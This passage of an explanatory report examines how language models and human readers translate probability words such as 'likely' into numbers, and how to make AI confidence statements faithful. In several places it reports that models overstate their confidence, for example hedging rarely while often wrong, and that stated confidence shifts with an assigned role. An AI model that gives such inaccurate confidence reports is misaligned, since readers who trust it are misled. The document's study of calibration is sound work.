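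Translating the prompts into Chinese affected some phrases more than others. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points for both GPT models, while the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. Such large changes suggest that the Chinese phrase meant something else. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect there will be a strike" means nearly the opposite of "we doubt there will be a strike".

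ERNIE-4.0 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases, but the model was prompted in Chinese and the 123 people were surveyed in English. Comparing ERNIE with the GPT models is fairer, because all three answered the same Chinese prompts. ERNIE's median for "almost certain" still differed from GPT-3.5's by 11.5 points and from GPT-4's by 7.5. A company that serves users in several languages therefore can't assume that a definition it has checked in English holds in the others, or that two models will interpret the same Chinese phrase the same way.

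### Choosing among the IPCC's words

So far the models have mostly been reading probability words, but to write a forecast they have to do the reverse and choose a word for a probability. Tang and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2024. They gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and had it choose a word, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next one would be below a certain height. GPT-4 did better than random guessing but was far from consistent. On one measure it scored almost perfectly only because it kept choosing the same word.

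*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) set a harder task for nine models, most of them small and open. Each model received 100 probability estimates for the same event, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as another AI system's output. The model then had to choose one of the IPCC's seven main likelihood words to describe the event's probability, and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how firm the forecast was. The events included floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights.

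The researchers drew the estimates from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. They set its standard parameters to α = m(n − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(n − 2) + 1, where m is the distribution's peak and n works like the amount of data behind the forecast. A higher n makes the estimates cluster more tightly around m. They used ten values of m, from 5 to 95%, and ten values of n, from 50 to 950.

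The score for likelihood compares every pair of forecasts for which a model chose different words. A pair earns 1 point if the forecast with the stronger word has the higher m, half a point if the two are equal and nothing if the order is wrong. The total, J, is then divided by the highest possible total and reduced if the model used few of the words:

score = (J / highest possible J) × (log of the number of words used / log 7)

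A model that uses all seven words in perfect order scores 1. A model that orders its words perfectly but uses only three of them scores log 3 / log 7, or 0.56. One that always uses the same word scores 0.

GPT-5.4 scored highest for likelihood, at 0.96, followed by two of Alibaba's Qwen models at 0.78 and 0.70. The lowest score was 0.18. GPT-5.4 also chose the same word every time it was given the same forecast, and its choices hardly varied with the subject. The other models' scores changed with the subject, but not in any consistent direction.

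A model can score high without following the IPCC scale, because the prompt listed the IPCC's words without their percentages and the score only checks their order. The chances in the test ranged from 5% to 95%, so no forecast qualified as "exceptionally unlikely" or as "virtually certain", which the IPCC reserves for 99% and above. A model that always chose the narrowest correct IPCC term would have used only five words and scored at most log 5 / log 7, or 0.83. GPT-5.4 scored higher partly because it used all seven, including the two that didn't apply to any forecast under the IPCC's definitions.

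Cerda-Mardini and colleagues separately checked the words against published ranges. GPT-5.4's choices were 8 percentage points from the middle of the range on average, with almost no overall bias. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate how likely events were. This check is only approximate for a nested scale such as the IPCC's. The middle of the IPCC's range for "likely" is 83%, so a model that correctly used the word for a 70% chance would be scored as 13 points off.

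The models did much worse at describing how firm a forecast was. The researchers scored these phrases the same way, using n instead of m. GPT-5.4 again scored highest, at only 0.37, and the lowest score was 0.07. All nine models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and seldom used the extreme ones. Telling them m and n directly didn't help, so the poor scores didn't come from trouble working out those figures from the list.

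The scoring may be part of the problem. The spread of the estimates depends on m as well as n. Their standard deviation is about 1.9 percentage points when m is 5% and n is 150, and about 2.3 when m is 55% and n is 450. A model that called the first forecast more certain would be right about the spread but would lose points because that forecast has the lower n. When the researchers scored by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

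The cautious phrases may also have been reasonable. Even the widest set of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, which few people would call "completely uncertain". Unlike the IPCC's likelihood words, these certainty phrases have no published definitions, so nobody can say which one is correct for a spread of 7 points. Still, the result suggests that an AI system asked to add confidence ratings to its forecasts could call them all "somewhat certain", even when they are based on very different amounts of evidence.

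### From number to word and back

If one AI agent writes "likely" in a report and another copy of the same model reads it, the second should convert the word back to roughly the number the first used it to express. Petridis and colleagues tested this with a "roundtrip". They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own wording and asked for a number. If a model turns 43 into "about even" and "about even" into 50, the error is 7 points.

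The researchers drew 30 numbers for each model and repeated the roundtrip five times for each, which made 150 trials. If x is the original number and y is the number that comes back, the model's result is its average error:

average error = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₁₅₀ − y₁₅₀|) / 150

A model that ignored the original number and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so any model with a higher error does worse than that. Even a perfectly consistent model can't reach zero error if it uses only a few words. If it can return only k different numbers, the best arrangement divides the scale into k equal parts, each 100/k wide, with one number in the middle of each. The original number is then at most 50/k from the nearest one, and 25/k away on average. The lowest possible average error is therefore 5 points with five words and 1.7 with fifteen.

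| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Floor (25/k) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

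GPT-5.5 had the smallest error, but GPT-5.4 came closest to its error floor. GPT-5.4 used only nine different numbers, very consistently. An error of about 5 points is fine for most practical purposes because it is much smaller than the width of the US band for "likely".

Four small models did worse than always answering 50. The researchers also shuffled each model's returned numbers 5,000 times to see how often random pairing would do as well, and Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company, although Claude Sonnet slightly outperformed the larger Claude Opus. Developers often use small models for routine steps because they are cheap. If one of those steps is turning probabilities into words for another model to read, much of the information may be lost.

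The floor is less informative for erratic models because it depends on how many different numbers a model returns, and a model that answers inconsistently can return many. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different numbers, which gave it a lower floor than GPT-5.5. But when given the same number five times, it typically chose about three different words.

The round-trip test also can't show whether a model uses probability words the way anyone else does. A model that used "unlikely" for an 80% chance and then converted "unlikely" back to 80% would score perfectly, but human readers would misunderstand it.

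### Which way the reader errs

Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 22% chance of server failure, but the operator reads the word as 16%. A backup that costs $20,000 and would prevent a $100,000 loss is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 20%. The operator therefore doesn't buy it, and the expected loss is $22,000, so the misunderstanding costs $2,000 on average.

The reader makes the same mistake when the event is good. A patient told that recovery is "unlikely" will be more pessimistic than the model's estimate justifies, and might turn down a treatment worth trying. Petridis and colleagues point out that the reader underestimates the chance in both cases, and that the error is falsely reassuring or too gloomy depending on the event. The same applies to "likely" if the model means 80% and the reader assumes 65%.

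The error is reversed when a person writes and a model reads. Ballon imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning a chance of 1 or 2%, and asks an AI assistant to turn the notes into an email. The assistant takes the word to mean a higher chance and warns the patient of "a meaningful risk". The patient overestimates the danger and may put off the vaccination.

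Models use some words for lower probabilities than readers expect. The four medical chatbots put "rare" at about 4%, while people read it as 10%. If a chatbot calls a 4% risk "rare", a typical patient will think it is more than twice as high. So no single correction, such as telling readers to assume a somewhat higher chance than the word suggests, would work for every word.

These examples assume that a model uses a word for the same chances it takes the word to mean. The roundtrip results support this for the best models, but only to within about 5 points. The upward shift for "unlikely" is about that size, and the published errors don't show whether the returned numbers were too high or too low. A model could therefore read "unlikely" as 22% but mostly use it for chances of around 17%, and people would then understand it correctly.

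## Whether an AI's word matches its own confidence

A verbal scale turns a probability into a word, so it helps only if an AI system has a usable probability and chooses its words to match. Models often don't do both. In a test by Duan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" about the cause of a patient's stomach trouble. The cause it named was wrong, and the model settled on it in only one of five other attempts at the same question.

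### Two parts of the reader's error

The error a reader ends up with is the sum of two others:

reader's number − truth = (model's estimate − truth) + (reader's number − model's estimate)

The estimation error is the model's estimate minus the truth, meaning how often the event happens in cases like this one. The communication error is the reader's number minus the model's estimate.

Suppose 60% of pumps with a certain fault fail within a month. A model estimates the chance at 70% and writes "very likely", which the plant manager takes to mean 85%. The estimation error is +10 points and the communication error is +15, so the manager's estimate is 25 points too high.

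With another fault, 75% of pumps fail. The model estimates 60% and writes "likely", which the manager reads as 75%. The model's error of −15 points and the manager's error of +15 points cancel out, so the manager gets the right number by luck. If the developer improved the model's estimate to 75%, the model would write "very likely", which the manager would again read as 85%. The manager's number would then be 10 points too high, even though the model's estimate was now correct.

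Faithful wording, which matches the model's own probability, can reduce only the communication error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that it is still achievable, because reporting confidence doesn't require determining whether the answer is right. They call the remaining errors, where the model is confident but wrong, "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

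### Ways to obtain a model's probability

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used these probabilities to measure a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two words. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

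Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, though, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". After a harmless change to the prompt, it assigns them 20% and 40%. The most probable phrase has changed, but the total for urgent action is still 60%. That total is the chance that the model will write such a phrase, and someone has to check it against known cases before treating it as the chance that a patient needs urgent care. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it more overconfident.

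Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how many answers agree. This doesn't require access to token probabilities and can handle differences in wording, but it takes more computation, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look certain. It can also mislead when the question is about the future. A model that puts the chance of rain at 30% might answer "no" every time it is asked whether it will rain, and so appear 100% sure that it won't.

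The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good their explanations were. The number can also depend on things unrelated to the answer. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The match between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy varied drastically between roles. Across their tests, the average gap reached 44 percentage points.

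Researchers disagree about which method works best. Dixon found that token probabilities beat stated numbers for two models assessing market conditions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compares 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and reports that confidence expressed in words beat both of these methods. It also reports that accurate models were not necessarily good at judging when they were wrong.

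None of these methods separates right answers from wrong ones well enough for a model to rely on staying silent when it might be wrong. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has well-calibrated confidence scores, which rank a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, which it could instead give with a hedge.

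### VOCAL and the value of a model's words

If a model already hedges, its past answers can show how often it is right when it uses each phrase. Duan and colleagues designed VOCAL to measure this. They gave models questions from six tests of mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, asked them to include uncertainty phrases in their answers, and recorded which phrases appeared and whether each answer was right. They used 300 questions from each test to fit the method.

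VOCAL gives each phrase a value c between 0 and 1, averages the values if an answer contains several phrases, and then adjusts them to make the total penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −log c if the answer is right, or −log(1 − c) if it is wrong

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, uses "almost certain" as the only probability phrase in each, and gets 68 right. If c, the probability assigned to the phrase, is 0.92, which is roughly what people take it to mean, the total penalty is 86.5, mostly from the 32 wrong answers. The penalty is lowest, at 62.7, when c is 0.68. For a phrase that appears alone, the best value of c is therefore the share of answers that are right.

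Rare phrases provide little data, so VOCAL adds a second penalty when similar phrases have different values. It measures similarity by shared fragments of text, which is a crude way to compare meaning, since "likely" and "unlikely" share most of their letters but have opposite meanings.

The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Phrase | Value for GPT-4o | People's reading |
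|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| Confident | 84% | 90% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

A reader who takes GPT-4o's "almost certain" at face value would overestimate its chance of being right by about 24 points. The values at the bottom of the table are less believable. The 0% for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. "Very likely" has the same value as seven other phrases in the full list, including "because" and "can", which suggests there was too little data to tell them apart. Even the figure for "almost certain" may be rough. If it came from 20 answers, its standard error would be about 10 points.

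The fitted values are also only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, human readings of GPT-4o's phrases ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. VOCAL's values did so about 60% of the time on those problems and 70% on SciQ.

A phrase's value can change greatly with the subject. For GPT-3.5, "not completely confident" corresponded to 76% on the science questions and 0.3% on medical exam questions. Some of this difference is probably noise, because on the medical questions "likely" corresponded to 99.7% and "highly likely" to 0.8%, which makes no sense as a scale.

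In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) provide better evidence from tests of 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. For each phrase, they used the model's average confidence on one set of questions to predict its confidence when the phrase appeared again. A model could therefore do well even if its answers were wrong or it used phrases unusually, as long as it used them consistently. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points on questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from other sets. All 13 models did worse on questions from other sets.

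Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by only 12 points on other sets, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which made the confidence easy to predict and the choice of phrase almost uninformative. Most models' phrases kept a fairly consistent order of confidence across subjects, but in several cases this was largely because the models were more confident when they didn't hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

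### Training models to hedge faithfully

Developers can also train a model to use words that match its confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, using the models' own answers as training material.

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in practice, because nearly all the answers made only one claim.
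3. A second model checks how many of the other nine answers are consistent with the claim. If six are, the confidence is 67%.
4. A fixed table turns the confidence into a word, in this case "likely".
5. Another model works the word into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end.

The researchers repeated this for 5,654 questions and trained each model on the hedged versions of its own answers. The training did not require telling the models which answers were right. A trained model hedges in a single attempt, without having to answer the question repeatedly. The table shows the main set of words and an alternative set the researchers tried.

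| Confidence | Main word | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | Highly improbable |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | Improbable |
| 20–30% | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | Uncertain |
| 40–55% | Possible | Maybe |
| 55–70% | Likely | Reasonably possible |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | Good chance |
| 80–90% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 90–100% | Certain | Definite |

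The researchers scored faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between how confident the wording sounds and how confident the model is. An answer that sounds 95% sure when the model's confidence is 25% scores 0.3. They averaged the scores within each of ten confidence levels and then across the levels, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 and a perfectly faithful one gets 1.

Before training, the three models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to 0.55–0.59, while training with the words worked into the sentences raised them to 0.71–0.79. One model was also tested on two other sets of questions, and its gains carried over. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and it scored 0.80 with the alternative words. A version that gave numbers instead of words scored 0.81, so neither format seems much harder to learn.

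These scores apply to readers who know the table, because GPT-5 used the same bands to judge the strength of the wording. Surveys differ on whether ordinary readers place "likely" inside its band here or above it. "Impossible" is a worse fit, because people put it at 0 or 1% on average and here it covers chances of up to 10%. The results are strong evidence that a model can learn to follow a scale, but they don't show that this scale suits the public.

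The trained models' answers could also sound odd. One model labelled 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", in effect giving answers marked as almost surely wrong. The questions were about obscure facts, so the low confidence was usually justified, but a person would say "I don't know". The method also doesn't correct errors made with high confidence, and nobody has shown that it works for long answers with many claims.

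*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) criticises such fixed sentence patterns as unnatural and repetitive. Its method first trains a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence score that matches the agreement among the model's repeated answers. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and the training gives more weight to good answers for which this prediction is accurate. A separate model then rewrites the text, replacing the scores with suitable phrases. Human evaluators preferred this hedging to that of the strongest rival method in 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Because scoring and wording are separate steps, a developer can also change the verbal scale without retraining the first model.

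### Users overestimate accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its explanations alone. They showed 301 people in the US answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, people consistently overestimated the answers' accuracy. They also rated a right answer above a wrong one only 59 to 60% of the time, while the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Readers therefore didn't get some of the useful information about reliability contained in the models' confidence.

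The models were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, so the estimation and communication errors added together. On the trivia questions, the model was somewhat underconfident.

The researchers then varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest were bare statements of about nine words, and the longest typically ran 64 to 115 words. People responded to the phrases as intended, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a negligible difference. A chatbot that accurately states its uncertainty but adds a long explanation may therefore still lead people to trust its answer too much.

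To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match. Overestimation shrank, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three levels of wording were enough to produce both improvements. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most people knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

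The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overestimate the accuracy of models in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high. The models are also old, and newer ones are more accurate.

Training may partly explain why models sound so sure. Assistants learn from people's ratings of their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that raters prefer long, detailed explanations. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which the software that predicts these ratings scored hedged answers below plain statements. They also describe a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT tried to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers.

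### One word with several values

If the answers one model calls "almost certain" are right 68% of the time on science questions, and that figure differs for other models or subjects, users can't rely on a single table to interpret the phrase. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question and gets "likely" from one and "very likely" from the other can't conclude that the second is more confident. Attaching an official definition could even do harm, because the US scale defines "almost certain" as 95 to 99%, and printing that range beside answers that are right 68% of the time would make a false impression look authoritative.

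It is safer for a developer to compare a model's confidence with its record on checked questions in the same subject, correct the number, and only then choose a word from the scale. At 68%, the right word would be "likely" on the US, UK, NATO and IPCC scales. When Duan and colleagues adjusted VOCAL's scores for GPT-4o in this way on three tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13 percentage points to 3.

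The correction needs questions with known answers, which are plentiful for school science but scarce for topics such as the chance of a coup. It may also stop working when the developer updates the model or users ask new kinds of questions, so the developer has to keep checking it. Without a record to check against, a scale can only make the model's wording consistent, and the probability behind the word may still be wrong.

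## Whether stating a definition or a number corrects the reader

A reader may misunderstand a probability word even when the model's estimate is right and the word matches a published scale. Institutions usually try to prevent this by printing the scale somewhere in the report. In experiments, printing the scale has barely helped, while putting a number next to the word has helped much more.

### Experiments with climate sentences

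Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's method on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, including one saying heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they used a slider to mark the probability they thought the report's writers meant, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

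One group received no guidance. A second saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range in every sentence, which was the IPCC's full band for one group and a narrower range within it for the other.

The table made little difference. Only 6% of the ranges people gave without guidance lay entirely within the IPCC's bands, compared with 14% for people who had the table. Inline numbers worked better. Best estimates fell outside the official band 53% of the time in the two groups without inline numbers and 41% in the two groups with them.

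Budescu's team later ran a larger version of the study in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numerical band beside each word. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that fell within the official band.

| IPCC word | Table available | Band beside the word |
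|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Stating the numerical range in the text roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme words, and the pattern was similar in every country. It also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which matters for an AI system that answers in dozens of them. But even then, people gave an estimate outside the range 60% of the time.

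### Four ways to show the US definitions

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale. They gave 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Some people saw no definitions. Others could click a link to the full table, hover over the word to see its band, or read the band in brackets beside the word.

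The researchers compared each person's range with the official band. They divided the width of the part the two had in common by the total width the two covered:

overlap = shared width / (highest upper end − lowest lower end)

For example, suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%. The US band is 5 to 20%. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

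The average overlap was 32% with no definitions, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with the band in brackets. The link and the pop-up helped little, mainly because people rarely used them. Only 47% of people with the link clicked it, and those who did clicked it for an average of two of the eight sentences, so the group looked up about 12% of the words (0.47 × 2/8). This is close to the rate in the 24-country study, where participants opened the table one time in eight. People with the pop-up reported using it for about 26% of the words.

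These rates are low enough to explain the results. Suppose that looking up a word raised the overlap by 34 points, as the brackets did, and that not looking it up changed nothing. The average overlap would then be 32 + 0.12 × 34, or 36%, with the link and 41% with the pop-up, both close to the actual figures. This calculation is rough because someone who opened the table once could have left it open for later sentences.

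In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) argued that the overlap measure is too harsh. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 65 to 70% agrees completely with the US band of 55 to 80%, but scores only 20% (5/25) because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin instead calculated the share of a person's own range that lies within the band, which is 100% in this example. When they re-analysed the data this way, agreement rose in all four formats, but brackets still had an advantage.

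Neither measure can show whether people understood the forecast better. With brackets, the question included the answer, so some people may have copied it. Participants also made no decisions based on the forecasts.

### Words, numbers or both

These experiments did not test a number with no word. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested that format with 1,202 people in the US and Canada. Participants saw NATO's table and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One version was "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive." Another added NATO's range of 60 to 90% after "likely", and a third gave only the range. Other participants read "unlikely", with its range of 10 to 40%, or a forecast that half the civilians would die. Participants could look at the table again before giving their estimates, but not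 while giving them.

Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of best estimates fell within NATO's band when the forecast used only a word. The share was 69% when the forecast gave the numerical range, with or without the word.

The percentages in the table also did little for people who saw only a word in the forecast. Some of them were given a table that listed NATO's words in order without the numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who saw the full table, but their ranges matched the official bands slightly less well.

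The experiment probably makes NATO's words look worse than they are. In the groups that saw only a word, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", which is very different from the answers in other surveys. The forecast concerned "half" of the civilians, so some people may have confused the share who would survive with the chance that the forecast was right. Still, numbers kept their advantage when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, and that advantage fits the earlier results.

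The table below compares the share of best estimates that fell within the official band in four experiments. The figures for the first, a 2012 study by Budescu's team, come from Wintle and colleagues.

| Experiment | Scale | No definitions | Table provided | Band beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's 2012 study | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu's 24-country study | IPCC | – | 27% | 40% |
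| Wintle and colleagues | US | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | – | 40% | 69% |

People who saw no definitions agreed with the US scale more often than people who saw inline numbers agreed with the IPCC scale. The sentences and participants differed, so the scales may not explain the whole gap. But the IPCC's bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are only 10 percentage points wide and lie at the ends of the range, where few people would put these words.

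### Why readings drift towards 50%

In all 25 samples of the 24-country study, people read the IPCC's words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. For "very likely", the vast majority answered around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Part of this drift comes from the IPCC's definitions. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85% is using the phrase much as other people do, but the IPCC defines it as at least 90%, so 85% counts as too close to the middle.

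Mistakes also tend to pull averages towards 50%. If a word means 95%, an answer can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. If 90 out of 100 people correctly answer 95% and the other ten guess at random, averaging 50%, the overall average will be 90.5%, even though most people understood the word.

Some people may also answer 50% to mean "I don't know". In the NATO experiment, 37% of those who saw only a word gave a best estimate between 49 and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw a word and a range and 6% of those who saw only a range. About 11% of the word-only group gave the same number for the lowest and highest values. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people can't easily turn a probability word into a number. The word "half" in the forecast could also explain some of the answers near 50%.

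Negatives may have added to the drift in the 2009 experiment. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This produced some double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones were "unlikely" not to become more intense. If three-quarters of readers understood such a sentence and answered 20%, while the rest missed a negative and answered 80%, the average answer would be 35%.

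Readers' opinions about climate change may also affect how they interpret probability words. Budescu's later studies found that people's interpretations were related to their ideology and beliefs about the climate, but the 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern.

In the experiment with US definitions, only "very likely" and "very unlikely" drifted towards 50%. People put "likely" at 73% on average and "unlikely" at 29%, each slightly further from 50% than the middle of its official band.

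### The case against defined words

In 2019, a group of climate scientists proposed a scale that assigns numerical ranges to probability words, for use in studies of how climate change affects extreme weather. Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu (2021) objected in *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively* that a large body of research shows such scales communicate uncertainty ineffectively. They added that institutions that want a scale anyway should base its ranges on how people actually use the words.

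The experiments above support the first objection, at least for scales printed in a separate table. Most readers don't look at the table, and those who do may not remember it. In the NATO experiment, looking at the table again just before answering helped people who saw only a word, but their answers still matched the official bands less well than the answers of people who saw numbers.

Some evidence supports the second objection too. Budescu describes a study that used Americans' everyday readings to set new bands for four of the IPCC's words. About 40% of answers from Australia and Britain fell within the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. This improvement is about as large as the one from inline numbers in the 24-country study, and readers don't have to do anything differently. But bands based on everyday use leave few words for extreme probabilities, because people rarely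 read any word as 1% or 99%.

A definition also can't remove the encouragement or discouragement a word carries. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

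One argument for keeping a verbal scale is that a broad term lets authors agree on a sentence when they disagree about the number. According to Budescu and colleagues, the IPCC chose words partly for this reason. This is an advantage for a panel that works by consensus, but readers often disagree much more than the authors could have. A quarter of the participants in the 2009 experiment took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and it is unlikely that any IPCC author meant a figure that low.

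Another reply is that the intended readers understand the words. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that officials from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". These officials may well know the scale better than Illinois volunteers do. But people who misunderstand a word usually don't realise it, so the lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the officials understood.

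The best reply is that even if no reader opens the table, a scale helps the writer by steering analysts away from the vaguest phrases and making it possible to check their calibration. That justifies having a scale, but not relying on it to inform the reader. Mandel and Irwin accept that a scale may be better than none where writing numbers is too much trouble, but add that it can also make a bad term official, such as the British "realistic possibility".

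### Objections to numbers

Giving a range answers the objection about false precision only if readers notice how wide the range is. Readers in the 2009 experiment did notice, since those who saw narrow ranges thought "very likely" was meant to cover about 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for those who saw the IPCC's full band.

A reader who sees "likely (60–90%)" could easily think the analyst had worked out that range for this particular event, when it may be only the definition of "likely". Mandel and Irwin cite this ambiguity as a reason to drop the words and use ranges only for the estimate itself. Budescu and colleagues would keep the words but let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, so one event could be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)".

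Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they feared the figures would look like scientific measurements, but later accepted them. This account comes from the person who promoted the practice, so it may be somewhat favourable.

A second objection is that many people are bad with numbers. In both the US and NATO experiments, less numerate people agreed less with the official meanings, but the correlations were only about 0.2, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. More importantly, a defined word is no easier for these readers, since they have to understand the same percentages in the table. Neither experiment shows that they would do better with words alone.

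The third objection, that users prefer words, applies mostly to the people who write forecasts, not to their readers. The DIA's 1976 trial of percentages is an example. Marchio traces it partly to Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought analysts should be able to use percentages if weather forecasters could. The reader survey was favourable, and a 1978 government review reported that officials in the defense secretary's office had also praised the figures.

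The departures of Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later probably did the most to end the practice. The committee that had pressed for clearer statements of uncertainty had already closed in 1976. Budget cuts, congressional investigations and foreign crises also distracted the agencies. The DIA had arranged courses on probability for its staff, but a CIA analyst who took one found no support for the methods back at the office. Marchio doesn't list confused readers among the causes. But the agency's survey asked whether the percentages were useful, not what readers thought they meant, so we can't tell from the trial whether the percentages improved understanding.

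### Forms of disclosure for AI products

The table and inline experiments used human experts' reports, so their results may not carry over exactly to AI. People might trust a chatbot's "72%" more than an analyst's, or less. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues shows that people adjust their trust to how confident a model's wording is, but it didn't test numbers. Tables fail mainly because people don't look at them, and that probably applies to AI products at least as much.

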